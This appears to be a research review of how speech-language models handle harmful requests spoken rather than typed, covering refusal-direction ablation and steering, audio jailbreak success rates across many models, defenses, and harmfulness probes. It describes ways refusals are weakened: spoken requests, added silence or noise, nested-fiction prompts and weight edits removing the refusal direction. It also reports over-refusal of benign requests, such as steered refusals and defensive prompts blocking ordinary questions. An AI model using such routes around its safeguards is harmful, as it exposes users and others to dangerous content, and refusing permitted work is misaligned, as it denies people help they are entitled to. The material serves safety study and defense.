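# Harmfulness and Refusal Signals in Speech-Language Models When Harmful Requests Are Spoken

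## How a speech-language model takes in a request, and what can be read inside it

A speech-language model is a language model that accepts audio directly, so a user can speak a request instead of typing it. Papers also call these models audio LLMs or large audio-language models (LALMs). Examples include Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox, Kimi-Audio and Google's Gemini. Developers usually build such a model by connecting an existing text language model to an audio encoder, a network that turns a sound wave into a sequence of vectors.

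Developers have usually fine-tuned the text model at the core to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, while still answering ordinary ones. Most of this safety training used typed text, so the model may not refuse when someone speaks the same words. Researchers can check this by counting refusals, or by examining the numbers the model computes while producing an answer to see whether harmful requests produce the same pattern when spoken as when written.

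### From sound wave to first word

A four-second spoken request, recorded at 16,000 samples a second, is a list of 64,000 numbers, while the typed version might be a dozen tokens (words or pieces of words). *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a survey by Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), describes three components that deal with this difference in length: an encoder, an adapter, and a language model. The adapter is more often called the projector, and the language model the backbone.

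The encoder is often a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Whisper first converts the signal into a mel spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands over time (*Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, 2024). Whisper's layers then turn the spectrogram into feature vectors. The Kimi Team's *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) gives the rate as 50 vectors a second, so the four seconds of audio become 200 vectors.

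The projector shortens this sequence and converts each vector to the size that the backbone takes as input. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) uses a simple version that concatenates each group of *k* neighboring vectors and passes the result through a single linear layer. With *k* = 4, the backbone gets 50 vectors. Training adjusts these only enough for the backbone to use them, so they need not match the vectors that the typed words would have produced.

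The backbone reads the projected audio, any typed text, and the chat template, a set of fixed marker tokens around the user's turn. It then writes its answer one token at a time. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, express this as

$$P(Y \mid a, t) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \tilde{e}_a, e_t),$$

where $\tilde{e}_a$ is the projected audio, $e_t$ the embedded text, and $y_{<i}$ whatever the model has written so far. Inside the backbone, each layer updates one vector per position. That vector is the activation (papers also say hidden state). At the last position of the prompt, the final layer's activation gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and those scores settle the first output token. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, can measure a lean toward refusal right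 there, as a "refusal margin" between the scores of refusing openers and compliant ones.

How to interpret a difference between typed and spoken requests depends on which of these parts the developers trained. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes the popular SLAM recipe, in which developers train only the projector and leave the language model frozen. The weights that produce refusals are then the same as the text model's, so any difference in how the model handles typed and spoken requests must come from what reaches the backbone's input. Other developers also fine-tune the backbone, which may change its refusals for typed requests too. Comparing its responses to spoken requests with the original text model's responses to typed ones then mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of speech input.

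### Vectors, tokens, transcripts and cascades

Models that start from a text chatbot usually take the path above, in which continuous vectors go through a projector. Other models use discrete audio tokens. A tokenizer replaces each stretch of sound with an entry from a learned codebook, and the backbone processes these entries much as it processes words. *GLM-4-Voice* (2024) uses 12.5 tokens a second, and *UniAudio-Token* (2026) lists the GLM-4-Voice codebook size as 16,384. Each token therefore carries at most 14 bits, and a second of speech at most 175 bits. The GLM-4-Voice tokenizer comes from a speech-recognition model, so it mostly keeps the information needed to recognize speech and loses some of the other information in the voice.

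Kimi-Audio uses both continuous vectors and discrete tokens. It downsamples Whisper's vectors to 12.5 per second, the same rate as GLM-4-Voice's tokens, and adds them to the embeddings of those tokens. Its backbone is a pre-trained text model that was trained further on audio and text, so there is no particular reason to expect its refusals to match those of the original model.

Another design also gives the backbone a transcript. Lu, Chen and colleagues' *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) produces the audio vectors with a Q-Former (a small network in which a fixed number of learned queries each gather information from the whole sound). Whisper's decoder can also transcribe the speech, and the embeddings of the transcribed words go into the input right after the audio vectors. Both Whisper and the language model stay frozen. When the transcript is included, the backbone receives a harmful request as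 text regardless of what the audio vectors contain, so a refusal is weak evidence that those vectors conveyed the harmful content.

In a cascade, a recognizer transcribes the speech and a text model answers the transcript, without receiving any audio vectors. Arora and colleagues call it a strong baseline for many tasks. However, it loses tone, emotion and anything else the transcript doesn't capture, passes recognition errors on to the text model, and adds delay. A cascade is also a good control. If it refuses a request that a speech-language model with the same backbone answers, the text model's safety training was evidently sufficient for that request.

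Speech-language models may work more like cascades internally than the diagrams suggest. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared each model's answers, item by item, with those of a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the same backbone answers from the transcript. On news-topic classification, Ultravox agreed with its cascade at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), and when both got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 to 0.85 depending on the task. Billa also decoded words of the transcript from the backbones' activations as they processed speech, and found that the models needed this text-like information to do the tasks. If a model roughly transcribes speech internally, the harm signals it learned from text could plausibly appear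 for speech too. But Billa tested tasks such as news-topic classification, sentiment and commonsense questions, not harmful requests.

### Measuring and changing an activation

An activation $h$ is a list of a few thousand numbers, and most of the work here looks for a single direction in that space along which harmful and benign requests differ. The standard recipe is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of benign ones, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer and token position, subtract, and divide by the length:

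$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}.$$

The projection $h \cdot r$ then gives a score for any new request. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, here to label requests as harmful or benign. It can use $r$ itself or learn its own weights, and it flags a request whose score passes a threshold. The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector in use needs a threshold, but AUROC doesn't depend on which one is chosen.

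Researchers can also change the activations directly. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, $h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$, and steering adds a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha r$. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of text requests in many languages, uses the score along one direction to test whether harmfulness is readable from the activations, and adds or removes the same direction to test whether it affects refusal. The second test is needed because a probe can detect information that none of the model's later layers use.

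Researchers also have to choose which position to read. Foo and Lee read speech models at the last position of the templated prompt, as one would with text. The projector has no such position, so they average over the whole clip there. Scores from the two places aren't directly comparable.

### The refusal direction in text models

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. For each model, they kept the difference that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing the model's other behavior least.

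The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating a single direction in each model, at every layer and position, made them refuse far fewer and write unsafe answers. Adding that direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Ablation doesn't eliminate all refusals, though. When Arditi and colleagues made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) was 79.9% for Llama-2 7B without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. In a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and refusals of benign requests stayed at zero.

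A more basic problem with interpreting the direction is that the models refused almost every harmful instruction in the contrast and answered almost every harmless one. The difference in means therefore reflects both whether a request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it, and the method cannot separate the two.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two signals using harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. The paper examines internal representations at two token positions in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests clustered together even when the model answered them. At the last token of the chat template, requests clustered by whether the model refused them. The template tokens seem to contribute to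 refusal, since Llama-3 8B refused 96% of harmful requests with them and 58.9% without them.

This gives two directions to estimate, one at each position. On Llama-2 their cosine similarity was around 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Steering along either one can produce refusals, so refusals alone can't show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right reply is "No", which is also a word used in refusals. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

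This is the best evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate signals. The claim that models still register harm in requests they answer is less well supported than the paper's summary suggests. A detector built from the harmfulness signal recognized 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had answered, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. A badly placed threshold could partly explain the lower rates, as Zhao and colleagues set it at zero and acknowledge that zero may not be the right value. The method of getting around refusals also mattered. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score itself, while other methods mainly lowered the refusal score.

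Follow-up work on text mostly supports the split between harmfulness and refusal signals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. Its broader claim that refusal depends specifically on harm holds for only two of the four models it tests, and the evidence for one of those two is only correlational. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and it finds a similar structure in five model families. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that harm is already readable in base models, before any chat training, and that the harm signal leads more strongly to refusal in the instruction-tuned versions.

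The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too vague to answer. Cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Ablating any one of them removed between 0% and 74% of a common pool of refusals, depending on the direction and the model, while ablating a direction estimated from all 11 kinds together removed 70% to 87%. Steering along nearly any of the directions, however, made the models refuse more, even when requests were harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

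Joad and colleagues conclude that steering along different directions has similar effects, as if they all turned one shared knob. Some of that similarity is a ceiling effect, because at the strengths used in their main results, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also finds that in Gemma-2-9B, removing the internal features that line up with one category of refusal selectively reduces refusals in that category, which a single knob would not allow.

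"The refusal direction" is best read as shorthand for a direction estimated from a particular contrast, and researchers use different contrasts. Arditi and colleagues compare harmful with harmless requests, and Foo and Lee do the same with speech. Lin and colleagues also try that contrast on speech, and they add a second one between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The second contrast holds harmfulness roughly constant, so the direction estimated from it should be closer to pure refusal.

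### An invented example of a detector that meets speech

Suppose a probe is trained on typed requests, with made-up numbers for illustration. Harmful requests score around +2 and benign ones around −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags anything above 0. This works very well on text, but three things go wrong when the same requests are spoken.

| What happens to the scores | AUROC | Harmful requests the probe catches | Benign requests it flags |
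|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| (a) Every score drops by 3 | 0.998 | 16% | under 0.1% |
| (b) The means shrink to ±0.3 | 0.66 | 62% | 38% |
| (c) One harmful request in five scores as benign | 0.90 | 79% | 2% |

In case (a) the harm signal is intact. Harmful requests now average −1 and benign ones −5, so the probe still ranks them as well as it did on text, but its threshold is too high. Lowering the threshold to −3 restores the probe's performance to its level on text. Modality drift, the average displacement of activations when a request arrives as speech instead of text, could cause this shift. Reporting only AUROC would hide the problem, while reporting only the catch rate would make it look as if the harm signal had been lost.

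In case (b), the signal has faded. No change of threshold would fix this, because to catch 98% of harmful requests again, the probe would have to flag about 92% of benign ones.

In case (c) the model mishears one harmful request in five as something innocent. Billa reports a real error of this type, though a harmless one. Both Ultravox and its matched cascade heard "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and placed the scene in New York instead of Toronto. The invented probe works well on the four harmful requests in five that the model hears correctly, but it does no better than chance on the fifth, because there is no harmful content left to detect. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.8 × 0.998 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90. Lowering the threshold is a bad remedy here as well, because catching 95% of the harmful requests would mean flagging three quarters of the benign ones.

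An AUROC of 0.90 could mean that the model misheard some requests, or that it heard them all but the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests moved closer together. If the means shrank to about ±0.9, the AUROC would also be 0.90, and the probe would catch 82% of harmful requests. A small study could hardly distinguish that from the 79% expected with mishearing. The score distributions would differ, however. Mishearing would produce a separate clump of low-scoring harmful requests, while the other explanation would produce a general shift toward the middle. Checking what the model transcribes would settle the question faster.

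### Hearing, registering, refusing

Whether a model recognized the words of a spoken request, whether it represented the request as harmful, and whether it refused are separate questions. Transcription checks and comparison with a cascade that has the same backbone help show whether it recognized the words. Scores read from its activations help show whether it represented the harm, and its output shows whether it refused.

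Refusal rates alone can't substitute for the other two. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests text models on encoded requests, makes this point. When refusals fall, the encoding may have damaged the model's representation of harm, which would call for more or better safety data. It may instead have disrupted only the later use of that representation, and then the repair would need to target how the model uses the signal. The study tried to distinguish these cases with a probe carried over from ordinary text, but withdrew the attempt because the probe wasn't reliable enough.

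A refusal can mislead in the other direction too. Joad and colleagues study incomplete and indeterminate requests, among other categories, and models often answer these with something like "I don't understand". A harmful request could get the same reply if the model can't make out the speech. Depending on how a study scores its outputs, that reply may count as a successful refusal even though the model did not recognize what the user asked for.

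## Refusal rates for the same request typed and spoken

The most direct way to compare speech with text is to give a model the same harmful requests in both forms and count the harmful answers. The difference varies a lot between models. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to about 10% of typed requests and 59% of the same requests when spoken. Several other models showed almost no difference, and two gave harmful answers more often when the requests were typed.

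### An early comparison

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, tested four open models (Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and two sizes of SALMONN) and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro. They used Google's text-to-speech system to make spoken versions of 350 harmful questions in seven categories, such as fraud and malware. Each model answered every question five times. They judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, a text model that classifies unsafe content.

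The paper's best-known result is that the open models had an average attack success rate of 69.14% on spoken questions. This measure counts a question as a success if any of the five attempts produced a harmful answer, so a model with an independent 10% chance of answering harmfully on each attempt would score 41%. On average, 51.4% of single attempts produced harmful answers.

Each spoken question came with a typed instruction asking the model for detailed steps. That instruction alone could raise the rate of harmful answers, so the fairest baseline is the typed question with the same instruction. Against that baseline, Qwen-Audio's rate of harmful answers per attempt rose from 19.5% for typed questions to 56.7% for spoken ones, and Qwen2-Audio's rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The increases were only 1.6 percentage points for SALMONN-7B and 6.2 for SALMONN-13B, and Gemini's rate stayed below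 0.5% for both typed and spoken questions.

When Qwen2-Audio was given audio with no accompanying text, it answered harmfully on 10.1% of attempts, compared with 6.6% for the plain typed question. The gap between speech and text was 3.5 points without the typed instruction and 17.2 points with it. Yang and colleagues compare the 10.1% with the original text model's 2.2% and don't discuss the 3.5-point gap. That smaller gap suggests that most of Qwen2-Audio's apparent weakness to speech came from combining a spoken question with a typed instruction. This may be because the typed instruction contains nothing harmful and pushes the model toward giving steps, but the experiment doesn't test this.

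The SALMONN results are weak evidence about refusal of typed or spoken requests, because both versions are built on Vicuna, a text model without safety training, and had little refusal behavior to lose. SALMONN-7B's harmful and safe answers mostly began with the same words, and many of the safe ones were irrelevant to the request. Qwen2-Audio's safe answers mostly began with explicit refusals.

### Typed questions with irrelevant sound

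In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the harmful question in text and added an audio clip of silence or random noise lasting 2 to 14 seconds. For Qwen-Audio, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer varied by up to 32.58% compared with the question alone. The paper generally gives such differences in percentage points, so this would be an increase from 19.7% to about 52%. Silence affected both Qwen models but hardly affected SALMONN, while random noise had a large effect on all four open models.

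Adding an audio clip to a typed harmful request can weaken refusals. Some of the gap in refusal rates between spoken and typed requests could therefore come from the presence of audio, not from how well the model represents harmful speech.

Yang and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in the model's activations. They averaged the final-layer activations over each query and plotted the averages with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep close neighbors together. Adding audio moved the queries to a different part of the map, abruptly in the Qwen models and gradually in SALMONN as the silence got longer.

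The plots show a form of modality drift, but they don't establish that it caused the extra harmful answers. If the average includes the positions occupied by the sound, it would move even if the activations at the words didn't change. Harmful and benign questions were already mixed together in these plots before any sound was added, so the plots can't show whether the sound made them harder to tell apart.

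### Twelve models on the same requests

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *JALMBench*, testing 12 models on 246 harmful requests from four existing text benchmarks. They used one default Google voice for the main spoken set and took one answer per request. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and answers that scored 4 or more counted as harmful.

On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken ones. But LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 account for the entire difference. Without them, the averages are 18.2% for typed requests and 15.8% for spoken ones.

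The table gives the rates from both studies. For Yang and colleagues, the rates are per attempt, and both conditions included the typed instruction unless otherwise noted in the row. All the requests were in English.

| Model | Study | Typed | Spoken | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | Yang and colleagues | 19.5% | 56.7% | +37.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Yang and colleagues | 10.9% | 28.1% | +17.2 |
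| Qwen2-Audio, no instruction | Yang and colleagues | 6.6% | 10.1% | +3.5 |
| SALMONN-13B | Yang and colleagues | 62.6% | 68.8% | +6.2 |
| SALMONN-7B | Yang and colleagues | 50.5% | 52.1% | +1.6 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Yang and colleagues | 0.1% | 0.4% | +0.3 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Peng and colleagues | 9.6% | 58.9% | +49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | Peng and colleagues | 12.6% | 41.5% | +28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | Peng and colleagues | 9.8% | 13.0% | +3.2 |
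| GPT-4o-Audio | Peng and colleagues | 0.8% | 3.3% | +2.5 |
| DiVA | Peng and colleagues | 5.3% | 7.7% | +2.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Peng and colleagues | 12.6% | 14.6% | +2.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Peng and colleagues | 4.1% | 5.7% | +1.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Peng and colleagues | 18.7% | 19.5% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Peng and colleagues | 6.9% | 7.3% | +0.4 |
| SALMONN-13B | Peng and colleagues | 38.2% | 38.6% | +0.4 |
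| SpeechGPT | Peng and colleagues | 29.8% | 20.7% | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Peng and colleagues | 56.1% | 27.2% | −28.9 |

Eight of the 12 models in JALMBench have gaps of 3.2 points or less between typed and spoken requests. With 246 requests, one answer changes the rate by 0.4 points, and the typed and spoken totals for Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN each differ by one answer. All eight models gave harmful answers more often to spoken requests than to typed ones. This hints at a slight general weakness to speech, but all the models were tested on the same recordings, so a quirk in those recordings could affect several models at once.

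Peng and colleagues argue that discrete audio tokens preserve text safety training better than continuous vectors do. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens and has nearly equal rates for typed and spoken requests. But the paper gives two values for this model on the same default voice, 19.5% in one table and 26.4% in another. The higher value looks more plausible because the model's rates for other English voices range from 24.8% to 32.5%. With that value, the gap between typed and spoken requests would be 7.7 points.

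The other models don't support the argument well either. Qwen2-Audio and DiVA use continuous vectors and have gaps below 3 points. VITA-1.0 and VITA-1.5 use continuous vectors from the same general kind of encoder, yet the gap fell from 28.9 points in VITA-1.0 to 2.0 in VITA-1.5. Between versions, the developers replaced the backbone, Mixtral 8x7B, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct and may have changed the training. These comparisons are uncontrolled, but they suggest that the backbone and training matter more than whether the model receives audio as tokens or vectors.

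The effect of language is harder to assess. Peng and colleagues translated the requests into nine languages and found that success rates varied much more across languages than across English voices. They suggest that rates fell because the models had little non-English training data. They tested only spoken requests, so their results can't be used to compare speech with text in each language. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) studied several languages and accents and found that spoken attacks succeeded more often than typed ones.

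### What can create or hide a gap

The typed refusal rates for six JALMBench models, including LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, may not be the rates for text alone. These models require audio input, so Peng and colleagues added one second of silence to the typed requests, and Yang and colleagues found that silence can change refusals in some models. One second of silence is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, but it could easily matter for a gap of two or three. Freeze-Omni accepts text only in its system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions, so its typed requests went there. A model may treat a request in that position differently from one made by a user.

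Misheard speech can hide or reverse the gap in harmful answers between typed and spoken requests. Spirit LM gave harmful answers to 56.1% of typed requests and 27.2% of spoken ones, which could look like safer behavior on speech. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's weak speech understanding. For example, if a model answers 56% of the harmful requests it understands but understands only half of the spoken ones, it will give harmful answers to 28% of spoken requests, even though it is just as willing to refuse.

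Most of these studies use synthetic speech, but this seems to make little difference. Peng and colleagues tried three other speech synthesizers and got average success rates of 21.9% to 22.8%, compared with 22.1% for the default voice. Six PhD students also recorded a subset of the requests, and the average for their voices was 21.5%. The largest difference between the default voice and the human ones was about 5 points, for SALMONN. Reading prepared requests aloud still differs from ordinary conversation, which has hesitations, corrections and background noise.

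The automated judges' labels agree fairly well with human labels. On 180 answers from JALMBench, GPT-4o's agreement with human labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.97. Yang and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.747 for Llama Guard 3 from earlier work on text models. A judge that is too strict or too lenient will usually move the typed and spoken counts in the same direction, but it can create a gap between them if the model answers spoken requests differently, such as with short or vague answers.

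A larger problem is that these judges score responses for harmful content and don't count refusals separately, so an explicit refusal, an irrelevant answer and a misunderstanding can all count as safe. Peng and colleagues noticed that Gemini-2.0-Flash and SALMONN often replied with something like "Sure" followed by no useful content. Such a reply usually counts as a failed attack, even though the model has not refused.

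Comparisons between studies also depend heavily on how the researchers posed the requests. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 28.1% of attempts in Yang and colleagues' study and 7.3% of spoken requests in JALMBench. The studies used different questions, judges and sampling settings, but when Yang and colleagues removed the typed instruction, their rate fell to 10.1%, close to the JALMBench result.

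### Gaps that appear only with harder prompts

When a model refuses almost every plain request, whether typed or spoken, the two refusal rates can differ only slightly. Prompts designed to get around refusals can reveal a difference that plain requests don't.

Yang and colleagues tested Gemini-1.5-Pro on 50 questions, each with one harmful word. The model gave no harmful answers when the questions were simply typed. They then used a typed prompt written to get around refusals and supplied the harmful word separately, spelled out in either text or speech. The model gave harmful answers on 10.5% of attempts with the typed word and 43.2% with the spoken one. A model can therefore seem equally safe on ordinary typed and spoken requests and still be much easier to attack through audio.

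JALMBench found similar results for other commercial models. One set of its prompts placed each request inside several layers of fiction. GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 2.0% of these prompts when they were typed and 24.8% when they were spoken. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the rates were 15.0% and 31.7%.

Across all 12 models, the same prompts worked better in text, with average success rates of 36.8% typed and 21.8% spoken. SALMONN's rate dropped from 68.3% to 1.6% when the prompts were spoken, and SpeechGPT's dropped from 73.6% to 13.8%. These two models may have failed to follow the longer spoken prompts. Persuasive rewrites of the requests worked about equally well in either form, averaging 86.3% typed and 90.4% spoken, but a request counted as a success if any of 40 rewrites worked.

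### Newer models and added defenses

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten more recent open models on 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. With no special attack, the models answered 7.1% of these requests harmfully. Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni answered none, while Voxtral-Small answered 19% and Audio Flamingo 3 answered 22%. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered only 1%, but its refusals may depend on the transcript it can receive alongside the audio. The study didn't test typed versions of the requests, so its results can't show whether the gap between speech and text has narrowed.

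Feng and colleagues also gave the models 100 benign requests. MOSS-Audio-4B answered just 1% of harmful requests but also refused 56% of benign ones, while Voxtral-Small refused only 1% of benign ones. The 56% includes refusals in which the model said it lacked the ability to help, so some of them may reflect limited ability. MOSS-Audio-4B may still be poor at telling harmful requests from benign ones, which a comparison based only on harmful answers would miss.

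Adding a system prompt that told the models to refuse harmful spoken requests cut the average rate of harmful answers from 7.1% to 0.3%, but raised refusals of benign requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. Audio Flamingo 3's harmful answers fell from 22% to zero while its benign refusals rose from 6% to 53%, so much of the improvement could be general caution. MiDashengLM's harmful answers fell from 13% to 2%, while its benign refusals rose only from 5% to 14%. Since the prompt made MiDashengLM refuse much more selectively than Audio Flamingo 3, it could evidently detect the harm in most of the spoken requests it had previously answered.

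Feng and colleagues also tried VoiceShield, a separate classifier based on Whisper that screens the speech before the model receives it. It produced a smaller reduction in harmful answers, from 7.1% to 4.4%, and increased refusals of benign requests to 30.7%.

Peng and colleagues compared three defensive prompts with two filters that check the model's answer. On plain spoken requests, the prompts reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 21.5% to between 9.2% and 11.9%. Microsoft's Azure content filter reduced it to 12.6%, and Llama Guard 3 reduced it to 0.4%. Llama Guard checks the finished answer as text, so it doesn't need to process the speech. Across the full set of requests and attacks, however, it left an average attack success rate of 35.7%, slightly worse than the 34.1% left by the best prompt, AdaShield. AdaShield also reduced accuracy on ordinary spoken questions by up to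 6.3%, while the output filters had little effect on it.

### From refusal counts to activations

Both comparison studies also plotted activations for harmful and benign requests, and the plots broadly match the refusal rates. Yang and colleagues paired each harmful question with a benign one on the same topic, such as manufacturing illegal drugs and preventing their manufacture, and plotted the final-layer activation at the last position. In Qwen-Audio, the typed harmful and benign questions formed distinguishable groups, but the spoken ones were mixed. In Qwen2-Audio, the spoken questions also formed separate groups, although the boundary was narrower than in text. In the SALMONN models, harmful and benign questions were mixed in both text and speech.

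Peng and colleagues found that in LLaMA-Omni, spoken requests fell into a single cluster whether or not they were harmful, while typed harmful and harmless requests remained separate. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless requests were separate in both forms. In GLM-4-Voice, typed and spoken requests overlapped.

The plots by Yang and colleagues are much weaker evidence than they appear to be that LLaMA-Omni and Qwen-Audio lose the harmfulness signal when a request is spoken. The final layer's activation at the last position determines the first output token, so a model that is about to refuse one group of requests and answer the other should separate the two groups there. If it is about to answer both, their activations may well look alike. The plots could therefore just reflect the refusal rates, and the final-layer plots in JALMBench are open to the same objection.

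LLaMA-Omni may not have represented the spoken requests as harmful, or it may have represented the harm at an earlier layer or position but still not refused, as Zhao and colleagues found for some typed requests. A final-layer plot could look the same in both cases. t-SNE also does not measure how accurately a probe could separate the requests.

Equal refusal rates are also ambiguous, because the refusal signal may still be weaker in speech. A model may refuse both versions of a request, but with a large margin when it is typed and a small one when it is spoken. A more difficult prompt could then remove the refusal only in speech. GPT-4o-Audio's results with the fictional prompts would fit this explanation, but counts of harmful answers can't confirm it.

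In commercial systems, a refusal may come from something other than the language model. Yang and colleagues point out that Gemini has an explicit safety filter, which could block a request regardless of what the model's activations represent.

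## Reading harm from speech activations with trained detectors

In JALMBench, LLaMA-Omni's final-layer activations for harmful and harmless spoken requests formed a single cluster, but the model may still have represented the harm at an earlier layer. A classifier trained on earlier activations can help check this. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) trained one on layer 21 of LLaMA-Omni, and it scored above 90% on eight of nine sets of spoken prompts.

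That classifier was trained on speech, so its results can't show whether a probe trained on typed requests would also work on spoken ones. A limited search of preprints found no study that applied a text-trained harmfulness probe unchanged to speech. The evidence for transfer is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from work on how the backbone processes speech in general.

### Why a text-trained probe might work

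A text-trained probe might work on speech if the backbone forms something like an internal transcript. Billa looked for such a transcript in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox by recording activations for 1,000 utterances at nine layers ranging from layer 0 to layer 31.

In Qwen2-Audio, a linear probe recovered about half of the spoken characters at layers 0 and 16, but only 29% at layer 31. In Ultravox, it recovered 3% at layer 0 and 20% at layer 31. Other probes still predicted the energy of the voice at layer 31, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.8 in both models. For pitch, R² was 0.48 in Qwen2-Audio and 0.31 in Ultravox. Speech activations therefore vary with the sound of the voice. A text-trained probe's training data doesn't include this variation, so it could disturb the probe's scores.

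Billa also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to earlier activations to find the words they most resemble. In Ultravox, about 1% of the tokens decoded this way at layer 16 occurred in the reference transcript, compared with 15% at layer 24 and 34% at layer 31. For an utterance that mentioned the House of Commons and a date in April 1992, the decoded text included "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share of matching tokens peaked at 23%, at layer 28. These results suggest that a text-trained probe is more likely to work on speech in the later layers. But the logit lens only finds content that already resembles output words, so the meaning of a request could be present in earlier layers.

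To see how useful these fragments were, Billa gave the text decoded from Ultravox's last layer to a separate copy of its backbone, Llama-3.1-8B. The copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's at a kappa of 0.94 on news topics, but only 0.25 on commonsense questions and 0.14 on sentiment. A few keywords can reveal the topic of a news story, but sentiment can depend on a single "not". Harmfulness probably depends on both keywords and exact wording. Keywords are enough to distinguish a request for bomb-making instructions from one for a cake recipe, but the word "kill" alone doesn't distinguish "How can I kill a Python process?" from "How can I kill a person?"

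In the most direct test, Billa erased the text information by using a method called LEACE to remove the directions that linearly predict an utterance's first word, at all nine layers at once. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3% on every task in both models. Removing the same number of random directions had much less effect on most tasks. For example, it lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics from 82.9% to 78.9%.

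Billa concludes that the models need the text information, but the size of the drop makes this harder to interpret. Guessing would get about 25% on the four news topics and 50% on positive versus negative sentiment, so a model at 0% has probably stopped giving usable answers. Billa also applied the erasure while the models were writing their answers, which could have damaged the output as well as the representation of the speech. After a different erasure, based on the character probe, Ultravox scored 63.8% on sentiment. There is good evidence that these models contain text-like information, but weaker evidence that they need it.

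A probe may not transfer even if the spoken words can be clearly recovered from the model's activations. In Billa's main results, the character probe recovered more text from Qwen2-Audio than from Ultravox at every layer, yet Ultravox behaved more like its cascade. A linear probe can recover characters from activations that the backbone processes quite differently from typed words.

### Detectors trained on speech

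Verma and colleagues start by looking for a layer at which recordings and their transcripts produce similar activations. They average the activations over all the tokens to get one vector for each recording and one for each transcript. At each layer they compute what they call the U-Score:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(t_i, a_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(t_i, a_j),$$

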